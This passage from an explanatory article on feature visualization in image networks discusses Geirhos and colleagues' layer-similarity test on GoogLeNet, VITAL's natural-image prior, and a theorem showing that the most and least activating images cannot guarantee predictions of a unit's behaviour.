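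### How unaltered networks process the pictures

Few networks contain deliberate traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They visualized its class outputs using Olah and colleagues' method, then compared each layer's activations for a visualization with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes.

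The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the network processed synthetic and photographed cats about as differently as it processed photographed aeroplanes and photographed cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This is convincing for the pictures they tested, although a picture can correctly show what a late unit responds to without activating every early edge and colour detector in the usual way.

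A natural-image prior should improve this result more than any of the others. Pictures with realistic edges, textures and shading should produce more typical activations in the early layers. Görgün and colleagues found something similar near the end of a ResNet-50. VITAL's pictures of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the clusters formed by real photographs, while those made with the older method lay far away. However, this comparison favors VITAL because it optimizes for such a match.

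Passing the check would still be little evidence of whether the image prior had added structure. An ordinary BigGAN picture of a cat, generated without any influence from the network under study, might pass easily. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their check can identify bad visualizations but can't confirm that a visualization is good.

### What the best image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no visualization method based only on the most and least activating images can guarantee good predictions for an unknown network. Even given both images and their exact activations, no rule for predicting the other responses has a lower worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint of the two activations. The result holds for general neural networks and for much simpler functions.

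Two weighted sums are enough to see why. Let m and g be the amounts of mower and grass in an image, each between 0 and 1, and consider two units:

a₁ = 0.9m + 0.1g

a₂ = 0.1m + 0.9g

Both units have the same best image, a mower with grass (activation 1), and the same worst image, one with neither (activation 0). But a mower without grass activates one unit at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, so predicting the same activation for both is off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

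A natural-image prior doesn't remove this problem, because the mower with grass is a natural image. But the theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and the 82% accuracy in the first prediction experiment shows that people can learn something useful about real units. The theorem also covers only the two extreme images. A method that draws varied samples and reports the activation of each provides more information, and a single sample of a mower on concrete would distinguish these two units.
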